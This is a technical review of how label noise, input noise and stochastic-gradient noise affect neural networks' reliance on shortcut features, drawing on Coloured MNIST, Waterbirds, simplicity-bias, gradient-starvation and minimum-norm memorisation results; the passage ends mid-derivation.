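# How data noise and stochastic-gradient noise affect neural networks' reliance on shortcut features

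## Core features, shortcut features and two kinds of noise

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network classifies inputs by a property that just happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues) gives a well-known example. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs classify mostly by texture, whereas people use shape, so a network might label a hairless cat with wrinkled skin an elephant. Ordinary testing rarely exposes the problem, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlation.

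How much a network relies on a shortcut feature depends partly on chance. Some of the randomness is in the data, such as wrong labels or corrupted images. The rest comes from the training procedure, which uses a small random sample of the examples at each step instead of all of them.

### Coloured MNIST

The usual test bed is Binary Coloured MNIST, which is simple enough to reason about by hand. It is based on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The digits 0–4 get one label and the digits 5–9 the other, and every image is tinted red or green. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) made 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green.

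A network can fit most of these labels in either of two ways. The shape of the digit is the core feature, meaning a property of the input that determines the true label everywhere. The colour is the shortcut feature: easy to learn, correlated with the label in training, and no guide to it in general. (Trained networks tend to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias.)

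A classifier that uses only colour scores 90% on ordinary test data, where colour again agrees with the label 90% of the time. It scores 0% on the conflict set, which contains only the images whose colour and shape indicate different labels (the green 0–4s and the red 5–9s). A classifier that uses only shape scores 100% on both, so the gap between the two classifiers grows from 10 points on ordinary test data to 100 points on the conflict set.

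Shortcut bias is the share of the conflict set on which a model follows the shortcut, so it is 1 for the colour-only classifier and 0 for the shape-only one. Li and colleagues calculate it from two kinds of image pairs: those with the same digit class but different colours, and those with the same colour but different digit classes. For each kind, they measure how much more often the model gives both images the same label than it should. The bias is the second figure minus the first, divided by two. The colour-only classifier scores −1 on the same-digit pairs, because it never gives them the same label when it always should. It scores +1 on the same-colour pairs, where it makes the opposite error every time, so its bias is 1. For the shape-only classifier, both figures are zero. Every pair contains exactly one conflict image, so the two ways of calculating the bias also agree for values between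 0 and 1, provided the model labels all the other images correctly and the two classes are equally large.

In both versions, a model that assigns labels at random has a shortcut bias of 0.5. Noise that makes a network worse at telling digits apart will therefore raise a low bias, even if the network uses colour no more than before. Accuracy on the images outside the conflict set helps to distinguish this effect from greater reliance on colour, because random labels are correct for half of those images and labels based on colour are correct for all of them.

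Definitions of bias also differ between papers. Hermann and colleagues use "core" for the more predictive of two features, even when it indicates the label only 90% of the time. In that case the best possible classifier would also give the shortcut some weight, and they count only reliance beyond that as bias. The choice of definition makes no difference on Coloured MNIST with clean labels, because shape always indicates the correct label and colour adds no information. It does matter when some labels are wrong and the colour matches the wrong label, because colour then carries information about the given label that shape lacks. Random label errors introduced after the colouring do not have this effect. They make both features less reliable, but colour still adds no information beyond shape.

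Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is accuracy that holds when the link between shortcut and label changes. Let colour agree with the label in a fraction r of the test images, and let nothing else about the images change. A model with accuracy a on the agreeing images and shortcut bias b then scores

r·a + (1 − r)(1 − b).

With a = 100% and b = 0.3, test accuracy is 97% when colour agrees nine times in ten and 73% when it agrees one time in ten. A model can therefore get a respectable test score while relying a good deal on the shortcut.

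For datasets with less tidy shortcuts, the common measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over groups defined by label and shortcut value. Coloured MNIST has four groups, and the colour-only classifier scores 100% in two and 0% in the other two. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a more natural example, called Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% test accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to predict hair colour and the shortcut is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still used both datasets,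 along with Coloured MNIST, as benchmarks for worst-group accuracy.

The Waterbirds network classified all of its training images correctly, including those in the rare group. It presumably memorised many of the 56 exceptions, using details peculiar to each image rather than a feature shared with other images. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the core feature.

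### The noise in a mini-batch gradient

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ, often millions of numbers, to lower a loss L, the average error over the N training examples. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way, with a learning rate η setting the size of the step. Full-batch training computes the gradient over all N examples. Mini-batch training, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates it from B examples picked at random:

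θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ,  where gₜ = ∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ.

The term ξ is the gradient noise, the random difference between the mini-batch gradient and the gradient over the whole training set. It averages to zero (reviewed in Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*).

The size of the gradient noise follows from elementary statistics, as *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi et al., 2022) explains. The covariance of single-example gradients, Σ, describes how widely they scatter around their mean and in which directions. The sum of B independently drawn gradients has covariance BΣ. Averaging them divides the sum by B and its covariance by B², which leaves Σ/B. For a batch drawn without repeats from a training set of N examples, *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton et al., 2017) gives the exact factor multiplying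 Σ as 1/B − 1/N. This factor is zero when B = N, so full-batch training has no gradient noise at any learning rate.

The learning rate comes in when the steps add up. One step moves the parameters by a random amount ηξ, with covariance η²Σ/B. Count each step as η units of time. One unit of time then holds 1/η steps, and their covariances add up to ηΣ/B. For small steps SGD therefore behaves roughly like a diffusion, a particle rolling downhill while random kicks push it about:

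dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of such kicks. Learning rate and batch size appear only in the ratio η/B, and that ratio sets the strength of the noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses a close relative, η(N/B − 1), which also counts the size of the training set.

At a learning rate η of 0.005, the ratio η/B is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ for a batch size B of 128 and 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ for a batch size of 640. The larger batch has a fifth of the noise variance, so its noise is typically smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Lowering the small-batch learning rate to 0.001 makes the two ratios equal. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with both settings, 0.001 with 128 and 0.005 with 640, and the learning curves nearly coincided.

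The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, also affects the amount of training, which complicates experiments on batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) note in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* that after s training examples the diffusion has run for a time t = (η/B)s. Cutting the batch size from 640 to 128, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, therefore multiplies both the noise variance and the amount of training, measured in diffusion time, by five. If shortcut bias falls, either change could be the reason.

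*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) also warns that the diffusion approximation can break down at large learning rates, though it reports that equations of this type closely track real optimisers across several kinds of network. Lavie and colleagues interpret η/B as a temperature only in special cases, such as when the noise is about equally strong in every direction.

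The formula describes plain SGD, but language models are trained with Adam, as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) points out. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Malladi and colleagues derive a different rule for it: to keep the dynamics roughly the same, the learning rate has to grow with the square root of the batch size, not in proportion to it. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) find that batch size can reverse which of Adam's momentum settings favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the parameters have little effect on the loss. For Muon, a newer optimiser, Dang and colleagues found no scaling rule that worked consistently across training settings. We therefore can't assume that a finding about η/B under SGD holds for Adam or Muon without testing it there.

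According to *Fishr* (2021), the original Coloured MNIST protocol uses Adam with batches of 25,000, half of the training set. By the exact formula, the gradient noise then has about 1/390 of the variance it would have with batches of 128. Many familiar results on this dataset may therefore come from training with almost no gradient noise.

### Four things called "noise"

Data noise is randomness fixed in the training set. The simplest kind is label noise, such as flipping a quarter of the labels at random once before training. The wrong labels are part of the loss, so they affect full-batch training as much as mini-batch training, and a large network can memorise them individually. On Coloured MNIST, this noise makes both features less predictive. Shape agrees with the given label 75% of the time instead of 100%, and colour 70% instead of 90% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Shape is still more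 predictive than colour, but the gap falls from ten percentage points to five.

Despite its name, label-noise SGD is a form of gradient noise, not data noise. It applies new perturbations to the labels at every step, so no example keeps a wrong label long enough for the network to memorise it. The perturbations make the gradient fluctuate from step to step, even when every step uses the whole training set.

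Input noise changes the images but not the labels, for instance by adding a random number to every pixel. Shape still matches the label 100% of the time and colour 90%, but either feature may become harder to extract. Colour is probably affected less, because averaging over pixels preserves a tint shared by many of them better than the outline of a thin stroke. The noise counts as data noise if it is fixed in the training set, but redrawing it at every step would again add fluctuations to the gradient.

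Noise can also degrade only the core feature, as in the original Coloured MNIST. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) first flips a quarter of the labels, then chooses each image's colour to match the *flipped* label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour therefore agrees with the given label 85% of the time on average, and shape only 75%. The flip rate is the same as in the plain case above, but colour is now the more predictive feature, so a network that relies on it does better on the training data than one that relies on shape. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A perfect shape-only classifier would have scored 75% in both.

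Results for one of these kinds of noise may not hold for another. A theorem about label-noise SGD does not by itself apply to a dataset with wrong labels, and an experiment on the original Coloured MNIST may give different results when the labels are clean.

Li and colleagues studied input noise and batch size together, on the version without flipped labels. Gaussian noise in the images raised the shortcut bias, and smaller batches lowered it. They explain this with a model that assumes separate subnetworks for the two features. The broader claim under examination is that data noise tends to increase a network's reliance on shortcut features, while gradient noise can reduce it.

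## 2016–2020: gradient noise, generalisation and simplicity bias

The idea that gradient noise helps networks learn better solutions is older than most research on shortcuts, and it came from a practical problem. Large batches let many processors share the work of each step, but networks trained with them often did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, measured the gap on six networks, training each with batches of 256 and with batches of a tenth of the training set until the loss stopped improving. Small batches gave better test accuracy every time. The difference was 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 points (63.1% against 57.8%) for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training accuracy was above 98% in all cases, so the large-batch networks also fit the training data well.

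Keskar and colleagues' explanation was that large batches lead to sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply. They measured sharpness by how far the loss could rise within a tiny box around the final parameters. For a deep CIFAR-10 network, the score was about 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones. On their account, gradient noise pushes the parameters out of narrow minima until they reach one wide enough to stay in.

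*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) challenged this account, attributing the gap to the smaller number of updates made with large batches. With 50,000 images, one pass through the data takes 195 steps at a batch size of 256 but only ten at 5,000. A 2021 survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, reports that adapting the number of updates can close the gap completely, and that batches of up to 8,192 images do not reduce accuracy on ImageNet if the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size.

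A large batch is therefore not harmful in itself. But noise could still matter, because raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size restores the noise as well as the amount of training. These experiments also used ordinary test data, on which a shortcut still works, so we can't tell from them whether the small-batch networks relied more on core features.

### Memorisation and the order of learning

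*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that SGD can fit completely random labels perfectly, with the same settings that work for real ones. As the share of corrupted labels on CIFAR-10 approached 100%, test error approached 90%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. This made good test accuracy on real data harder to explain, since an inability to memorise is evidently not the reason for it.

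*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from this puzzle, but researchers now view memorisation more favourably. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images. This can help if they later train on real labels, but it can also hurt, because the later layers become too specialised. Some memorisation may even be necessary. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) summarises work on datasets in which many examples have features that occur only once, so a network has to memorise those examples to predict their labels correctly.

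If networks can memorise everything, the order in which they learn things matters. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) conjectured that, early in training, a simple classifier can account for almost everything a network has learned about the labels, and that increasingly complex classifiers are needed later. It tested this on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes divided into two groups and shallower networks as the simpler classifiers. What the full network had in common with each shallow one levelled off and stayed flat, even during overfitting, so the full network was adding to the simple functions rather than replacing them.

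The conjecture's weak point, which the paper acknowledged, was that nobody knew the right measure of complexity. Later theoretical work has addressed some cases. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reviews results showing that deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves, under technical assumptions, that two-layer networks learn certain functions of Gaussian inputs piece by piece, and that learning slows near saddle points of the loss.

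In 2017, networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first seemed helpful, because the simple patterns were the ones that generalised and the complex remainder was noise. In Coloured MNIST, however, the simple pattern is the colour, which is a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argued that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's.

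### How a large learning rate can delay a pattern

Networks usually do best if training starts with a large learning rate and lowers it later. This is odd, because until the drop a small learning rate often looks better on both training and test data. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explained it by the order of learning. They constructed data with two types of pattern:

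- **Easy to fit, hard to generalise.** A linear classifier can separate the two classes, but the inputs are noisy and have many dimensions, so finding the right classifier takes many examples.
- **Hard to fit, easy to generalise.** The inputs point in one of three nearly identical directions. The middle direction has one label and the two outer ones have the other, so no linear classifier works. There is so little variation, however, that a network can memorise the pattern from a few examples.

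Suppose that 20% of the training examples contain only the noisy linear pattern, 20% only the memorisable one, and 60% both. With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the memorisable pattern and so fits 80% of the examples. The examples with both patterns then have almost no loss and produce almost no gradient. The network therefore has to learn the linear pattern, which needs many examples, from only 20% of the data.

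A network with a large learning rate first learns the linear pattern, from the 80% of examples that contain it. After the rate drops, it learns the memorisable pattern from the remaining 20%, which are more than enough to learn it from. In the formal theorem, there are about half as many examples with only the linear pattern as there are input dimensions. A network that learns from only these examples misclassifies a constant fraction of examples of this kind at test time.

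The large learning rate blocks the memorisable pattern through its noise. The network in the proof has ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. To tell the middle direction from its neighbours, some neurons must be on for an outer direction and off for the middle one. At a large learning rate, the noise keeps changing which neurons are on, so the network can't hold this arrangement. The proof tracks the quantity

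g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z),

where g is the network's response to the memorisable pattern, z is the middle direction and z ± ζ are the outer ones. For a linear function this is exactly zero. Li, Wei and Ma prove that it stays close to zero until the learning rate drops, which means the network treats the three directions almost linearly and cannot separate them. The linear pattern doesn't depend on a precise arrangement of neurons, so the network can learn it despite the noise.

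The theorem uses Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction as a simplified model of mini-batch noise. To test whether the effect occurs in practice, the researchers added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images. The patch indicated the class and was designed to be easy to memorise but not easy to separate. About 20% of the training updates used clean images, 16% used the patch alone and 64% used both. One network started with a learning rate of 0.1, which dropped to 0.004 halfway through the 60 epochs (passes through the data). A second used 0.004 throughout. A third also used 0.004 throughout, but with random noise added before each activation during the first half of training.

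The table gives accuracy on clean validation images, together with the results of two control runs on data without patches.

| Training method | Trained with patches | Trained on 10,000 clean images | Trained on all images, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate, then small | 87.6% | 76% | 90% |
| Small learning rate | 69.9% | 65% | 83% |
| Small learning rate, added noise | 81.4% | – | – |

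The controls are needed because a small learning rate does 7 points worse even without patches. With patches, the gap grows to almost 18 points. The small-rate network ended up much closer to what it could learn from 10,000 clean images than from the whole dataset, as the theory predicts. It still scored 92.8% on validation images that included patches, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem.

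The third run, which added noise at the small learning rate, is the most informative because large and small learning rates differ in more than noise. It recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, which is decent evidence that noise can keep a network from relying on a shortcut too early. The shortcut was rather special, though, because Li, Wei and Ma tuned the patch so that the two learning rates would not both ignore it or both overfit to it. They also tested on images without a patch, not on a conflict set where the patch indicates the wrong class.

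The bigger limitation is that the theorem relies on the memorisable pattern being *non-linear* for the noise to block it. Colour in Coloured MNIST is easy to fit and easy to generalise because a linear classifier can read it and it hardly varies. Nothing in the proof suggests that a large learning rate would hinder the learning of colour. If anything, the noise might delay learning the digit's shape, which is more complicated.

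### Simplicity bias under ordinary SGD

A year later, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) directly tested what networks do when a simple feature competes with complex ones, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A linear feature, with negative examples on the left and positive ones on the right, needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate from left to right, so five slabs need four pieces and seven slabs need six.

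Their main synthetic datasets had 50 features each, one simple and 49 more complex. In one of them, the simple feature was linear, the others were five-slab, and every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. An image version placed MNIST digits above CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck.

To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised some of them at test time by replacing their values with values from other examples. This broke the features' link with the label and left everything else intact. They then measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, using AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. If the AUC drops to 0.5, the network depends entirely on the randomised features, while if it stays at 1, the network can separate the classes without them.

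The networks relied almost entirely on the simple feature. Randomising it lowered the score to about 0.50, while randomising *all* the complex features left the score at 1.00 and hardly changed the network's confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. On the combined images, four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Networks could also learn the slab features, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the linear feature was removed.

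In these datasets the simple feature was as reliable as the others, so the networks could rely on it alone without losing accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with 49 seven-slab features that each predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone. Their test accuracy was 94–95%, but their training accuracy was 98–99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature could not explain. Simplicity bias can thus reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data.

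Changing the optimiser didn't help. Networks trained with SGD, Adam or RMSProp (which adapts the step size for each parameter) all scored about 0.50 when the simple feature was randomised, with each of four activation functions. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, also made no difference.

Shah and colleagues searched 180 combinations of SGD settings on the data with the noisy linear feature. Batch sizes ran from 4 to 256 and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3, so η/B varied by a factor of 19,200. They kept the run with the best validation accuracy for each of six network sizes. A network that made good use of the slabs would have exceeded 95% accuracy, and none of the six did. The best batch size was 16 for two networks, 64 for two and 256 for two, so there was no sign that small batches helped.

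This is the strongest evidence from the period against the idea that more gradient noise would be enough to overcome simplicity bias, but it is not quite conclusive. Every run in the search used a constant learning rate, so none tested the large-then-small schedule that Li, Wei and Ma had studied. Shah and colleagues also cautioned that some form of SGD might still reduce the bias, and their theorem doesn't rule this out. It proves that a network with one hidden layer will rely on a linear feature and neglect a three-slab one, but it assumes batches comparable in size to the whole training set, which leave little gradient noise.

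The order of learning again mattered, and changing it helped a little. They first trained a network to rely only on slab features, then continued training with a linear feature added. The network began to use the linear feature but kept some of its reliance on the slabs.

It is unclear how far these results extend to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because it is hard to say what the "features" of a real photograph are. They defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. In 2020, the evidence for deeper networks was experimental.

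### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature wins. Gradient starvation is an account of why the other one then stays unlearned. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term with a small model. All examples of a class contain feature 1, and a fraction p of them also contain feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfectly informative. Let α and β be the strength with which a hidden neuron responds to features 1 and 2, and let z be the weight that connects this neuron to the output. Under gradient descent on the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), the responses grow at the rates

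α′ = p · z / (1 + exp(z(α + β))) + (1 − p) · z / (1 + exp(zα)),

β′ = p · z / (1 + exp(z(α + β))).

The two terms in the first line come from the examples with both features and the examples with only feature 1. The network learns feature 2 only from the examples with both. Feature 2 also shares a denominator with feature 1, which causes the starvation. At the start, when both responses are close to zero, the denominator is about 2. Once the network has learned feature 1 well enough that zα = 5, the denominator is at least 149, even if β is still zero. The network already classifies the examples correctly with high confidence, so learning feature 2 would reduce the loss only slightly, and feature 2's gradient shrinks.

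Therefore, β never exceeds pα if it starts below that level. Suppose one example in ten has feature 2, and training stops when the network is 99% confident on every example of the class. Its confidence on an example with only feature 2 is at most 61%. Continuing training until confidence reaches 99.99% raises this limit to 72%. To show the effect with real images, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on these scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on the unaltered test images, which is worse than guessing.

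In this model the neglected feature is the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength, which is roughly how much a given change in the parameters affects the output through that feature. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two weakly coupled features starves the weaker in networks wide enough to be almost linear in their parameters. The result concerns the solution that training converges to, so on this account more training would not fix the problem.

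They illustrated it with points in two interlocking crescents. When a straight line could not separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes made the network use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. The standard runs in this experiment used full-batch gradient descent, so starvation can occur without gradient noise.

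Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty to the loss on the square of the network's outputs, which discourages the network from becoming ever more confident on the basis of one feature. On the original version of Coloured MNIST, which includes flipped labels, accuracy in the reversed-colour test environment rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by 3 points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because tuning on Coloured MNIST used the test environment, and the version of the method used on CelebA had four extra settings to tune.

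The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. On images with colour but no digit, it followed the colour exactly as often as the standard network, but with much less confidence. When a digit was present, its shape could therefore outweigh the colour. In this case the shortcut did harm mainly by reducing the network's use of the core feature, the digit's shape.

Gradient starvation also reconciles the two findings that seemed to conflict. In the patch experiment, whichever pattern the network learned first removed most of the gradient for the other, and noise helped by changing which pattern that was. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the network learned the linear feature first at every noise level they tried, which left little gradient for the slabs.

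Mini-batch noise may be especially weak once a shortcut fits the whole training set. The factor that shrinks the average gradient also multiplies the gradient of each example, so all of these gradients approach zero and so does the variation between them, whatever the batch size. (Label-noise SGD avoids this by perturbing the labels at every step.) The noise is more likely to persist in Coloured MNIST, where colour gives the wrong answer for a tenth of the images, and these keep producing large gradients until the network learns their shapes or memorises them. But the networks that ignored 49 perfectly predictive features were trained with ordinary mini-batches, some as small as 16, so they came to rely on shortcuts despite the gradient noise.

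## 2019–2024: why label noise makes the shortcut cheaper

On the original Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, standard training produces a network that mostly follows colour. Colour predicts the labels better than digit shape does in that dataset, so the result doesn't show whether label noise would also favour a shortcut that predicts *worse* than the core feature. Work published between 2020 and 2024 found a reason why it might. A network that fits all its training labels has to memorise the examples that its features misclassify, and label noise reduces how much more memorising the shortcut requires than the core feature.

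### Which label the colour follows

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the colours are based on the labels after some have been flipped, so colour agrees with the given label more often than shape does (85% against 75%). The two features disagree on 32.5% of the images, where colour matches the given label almost twice as often as shape does (21.25% of all images against 11.25%). The best classifier using only shape and colour therefore always follows colour and is 85% accurate. The standard network reached 87.4% in the training environments, presumably because it also memorised some of the images whose colour didn't match the given label.

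A flip rate of 10% would give the opposite result, because shape would then agree with the given label 90% of the time and colour still 85%. The two features are equally predictive at 15%. At the usual 25%, colour is more predictive, so a network can come to rely on it without any bias towards simple features.

The paper's method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), exploits the fact that colour predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other. It adds a penalty to the loss unless the same final classifier is optimal in both. This raised accuracy in the reversed-colour test environment from 17.1% to 66.9%, but lowered accuracy in the training environments to 70.8%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a shortcut can improve performance on test data from the same source as the training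 data.

If the colours match the digits' *true* labels and the labels are flipped afterwards, colour adds no information beyond shape, so the best classifier follows shape at every flip rate below 50%. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) built some variants in which colour depends on the final noisy label or on the noise itself, and another in which it depends on the digit's original label. If noise increases reliance on colour in that last variant, the cause must be how networks learn from a limited number of examples.

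### Memorising as few examples as possible

A large network can fit every training label in many different ways. *Invariant Risk Minimization* suggested, in an imagined conversation between two students, that training tends to find the simplest of these solutions, and that shortcuts are often simpler than the real pattern. In the students' example, predicting the label from the core feature takes a weight of a million, while predicting it from the shortcut takes a millionth or less.

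In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this kind to explain why larger models can have lower worst-group accuracy. They trained models on CelebA and Waterbirds with extra weight on the rare groups, so that every group counted equally in the loss. The smallest CelebA network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly fell below 40%, even though their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, a model too small to fit all the training data had the best worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, and no model that fit all of it exceeded 57.6%. Without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

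They reproduced the pattern with 3,000 synthetic examples. Each had 100 core coordinates centred on the label (+1 or −1) and 100 shortcut coordinates centred on an attribute that matched the label 90% of the time. The input noise had a variance of 100 in the core coordinates and 1 in the shortcut coordinates, so it mainly obscured the core feature.

The model relies on the shortcut here because doing so leaves fewer examples to memorise. The average of the 100 core coordinates has a variance of 1, so its sign is wrong about 16% of the time. The average of the shortcut coordinates has a variance of only 0.01, so it almost always identifies the attribute. A model that uses only the core feature therefore has to memorise roughly 480 of the 3,000 examples, while one that uses only the shortcut has to memorise just the 300 whose attribute contradicts the label.

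The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large ones levelled off at about 45%. Larger models did no worse than small ones when Sagawa and colleagues removed the information from the shortcut coordinates or made the groups equal in size, or when the core coordinates were less noisy than the shortcut coordinates.

To explain why training should favour less memorisation, they analysed a linear classifier with one core coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and many coordinates containing only noise. When such a classifier can fit all its training labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin.

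The classifier can memorise an example by adding a multiple β of that example's noise vector x to its weights. In many dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so this changes the output on the example by β‖x‖² and hardly affects any other example. It also adds β²‖x‖² to the squared norm of the weights. Changing the output by an amount m therefore costs

m² / ‖x‖².

Memorising an example increases a solution's norm, but by less when examples have more irrelevant variation. The shortcut solution has to memorise only the examples that contradict the shortcut, so the increase in its norm depends on how many there are. Any core-only solution has to memorise the examples where noise makes the core feature wrong. These are a constant fraction of all examples, so the increase grows with the size of the whole training set. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the shortcut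 solution has the smaller norm.

Under the resulting theorem, a sufficiently large model classifies at most a third of the worst group correctly, whereas a model without noise coordinates can classify more than three quarters correctly. The theorem requires at least 100 training examples that contradict the shortcut, and these can make up at most one in 2,001 examples, so the training set must contain more than 200,000. These conditions are extreme, but the simulations showed the same effect when one example in ten contradicted the shortcut.

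The theory also explains why giving the rare groups extra weight doesn't help large models. Once a model can fit all the training data, the minimum-norm solution is the same whatever the weights. Discarding majority examples works better, because a model that uses the core features then has fewer of them to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset reached 84.9% accuracy in the worst group and 88.9% on average, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the best small network trained on the full dataset.

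A classifier may rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is not noisy. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their core feature predicted every label and their shortcut only 90%, but the shortcut was five times larger in scale and so needed less weight. When the inputs included noise coordinates, the linear model used them to memorise the training examples that the shortcut got wrong, and it followed the shortcut on nearly all new examples. Without noise coordinates, it learned the shortcut first but then switched to the core feature, because it had no other way to fit those exceptions. In this model, the shortcut does lasting harm only if the classifier can memorise.

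### The price of a wrong label

Flipped labels give a network more to memorise. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) worked out how this affects whether the network relies on the core feature or the shortcut. They assume that the core feature classifies every example correctly before the flips, and that the flips are random. Under these assumptions, the core feature remains the better predictor.

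Let there be n training examples. The shortcut agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of them, and each label flips with probability η. A core-only solution is wrong about exactly the flipped examples, so it has to memorise ηn of them. A shortcut-only solution has to memorise two kinds of example:

- those where the shortcut matches the true label but the label has flipped, a fraction γη;
- those where the shortcut contradicts the true label and the label has not flipped, a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − η).

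The difference between the two solutions, as a fraction of the data, is

γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η) − η = (1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

For 1,000 examples and a shortcut that agrees 90% of the time, this gives:

| Flip rate η | Shortcut solution memorises | Core solution memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| 40% | 420 | 400 | 20 |

The difference shrinks because of label flips in the conflict set, which contains 100 of the 1,000 examples. At a flip rate of 25%, 25 of these get a new label that matches the shortcut. The shortcut solution no longer has to memorise them, but the core solution now does, so each flip narrows the difference by two. Each flip in the other 900 examples gives both solutions one more example to memorise, which leaves the difference unchanged.

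The shortcut solution still has to memorise more at every flip rate below 50%, so memorisation alone can't make it the cheaper one. The other part of the cost is the weight that each solution puts on its feature. Let ‖w_core‖² and ‖w_short‖² be these squared weights, and let C be the average price of memorising one example. The core solution then has the larger total norm if

‖w_core‖² − ‖w_short‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

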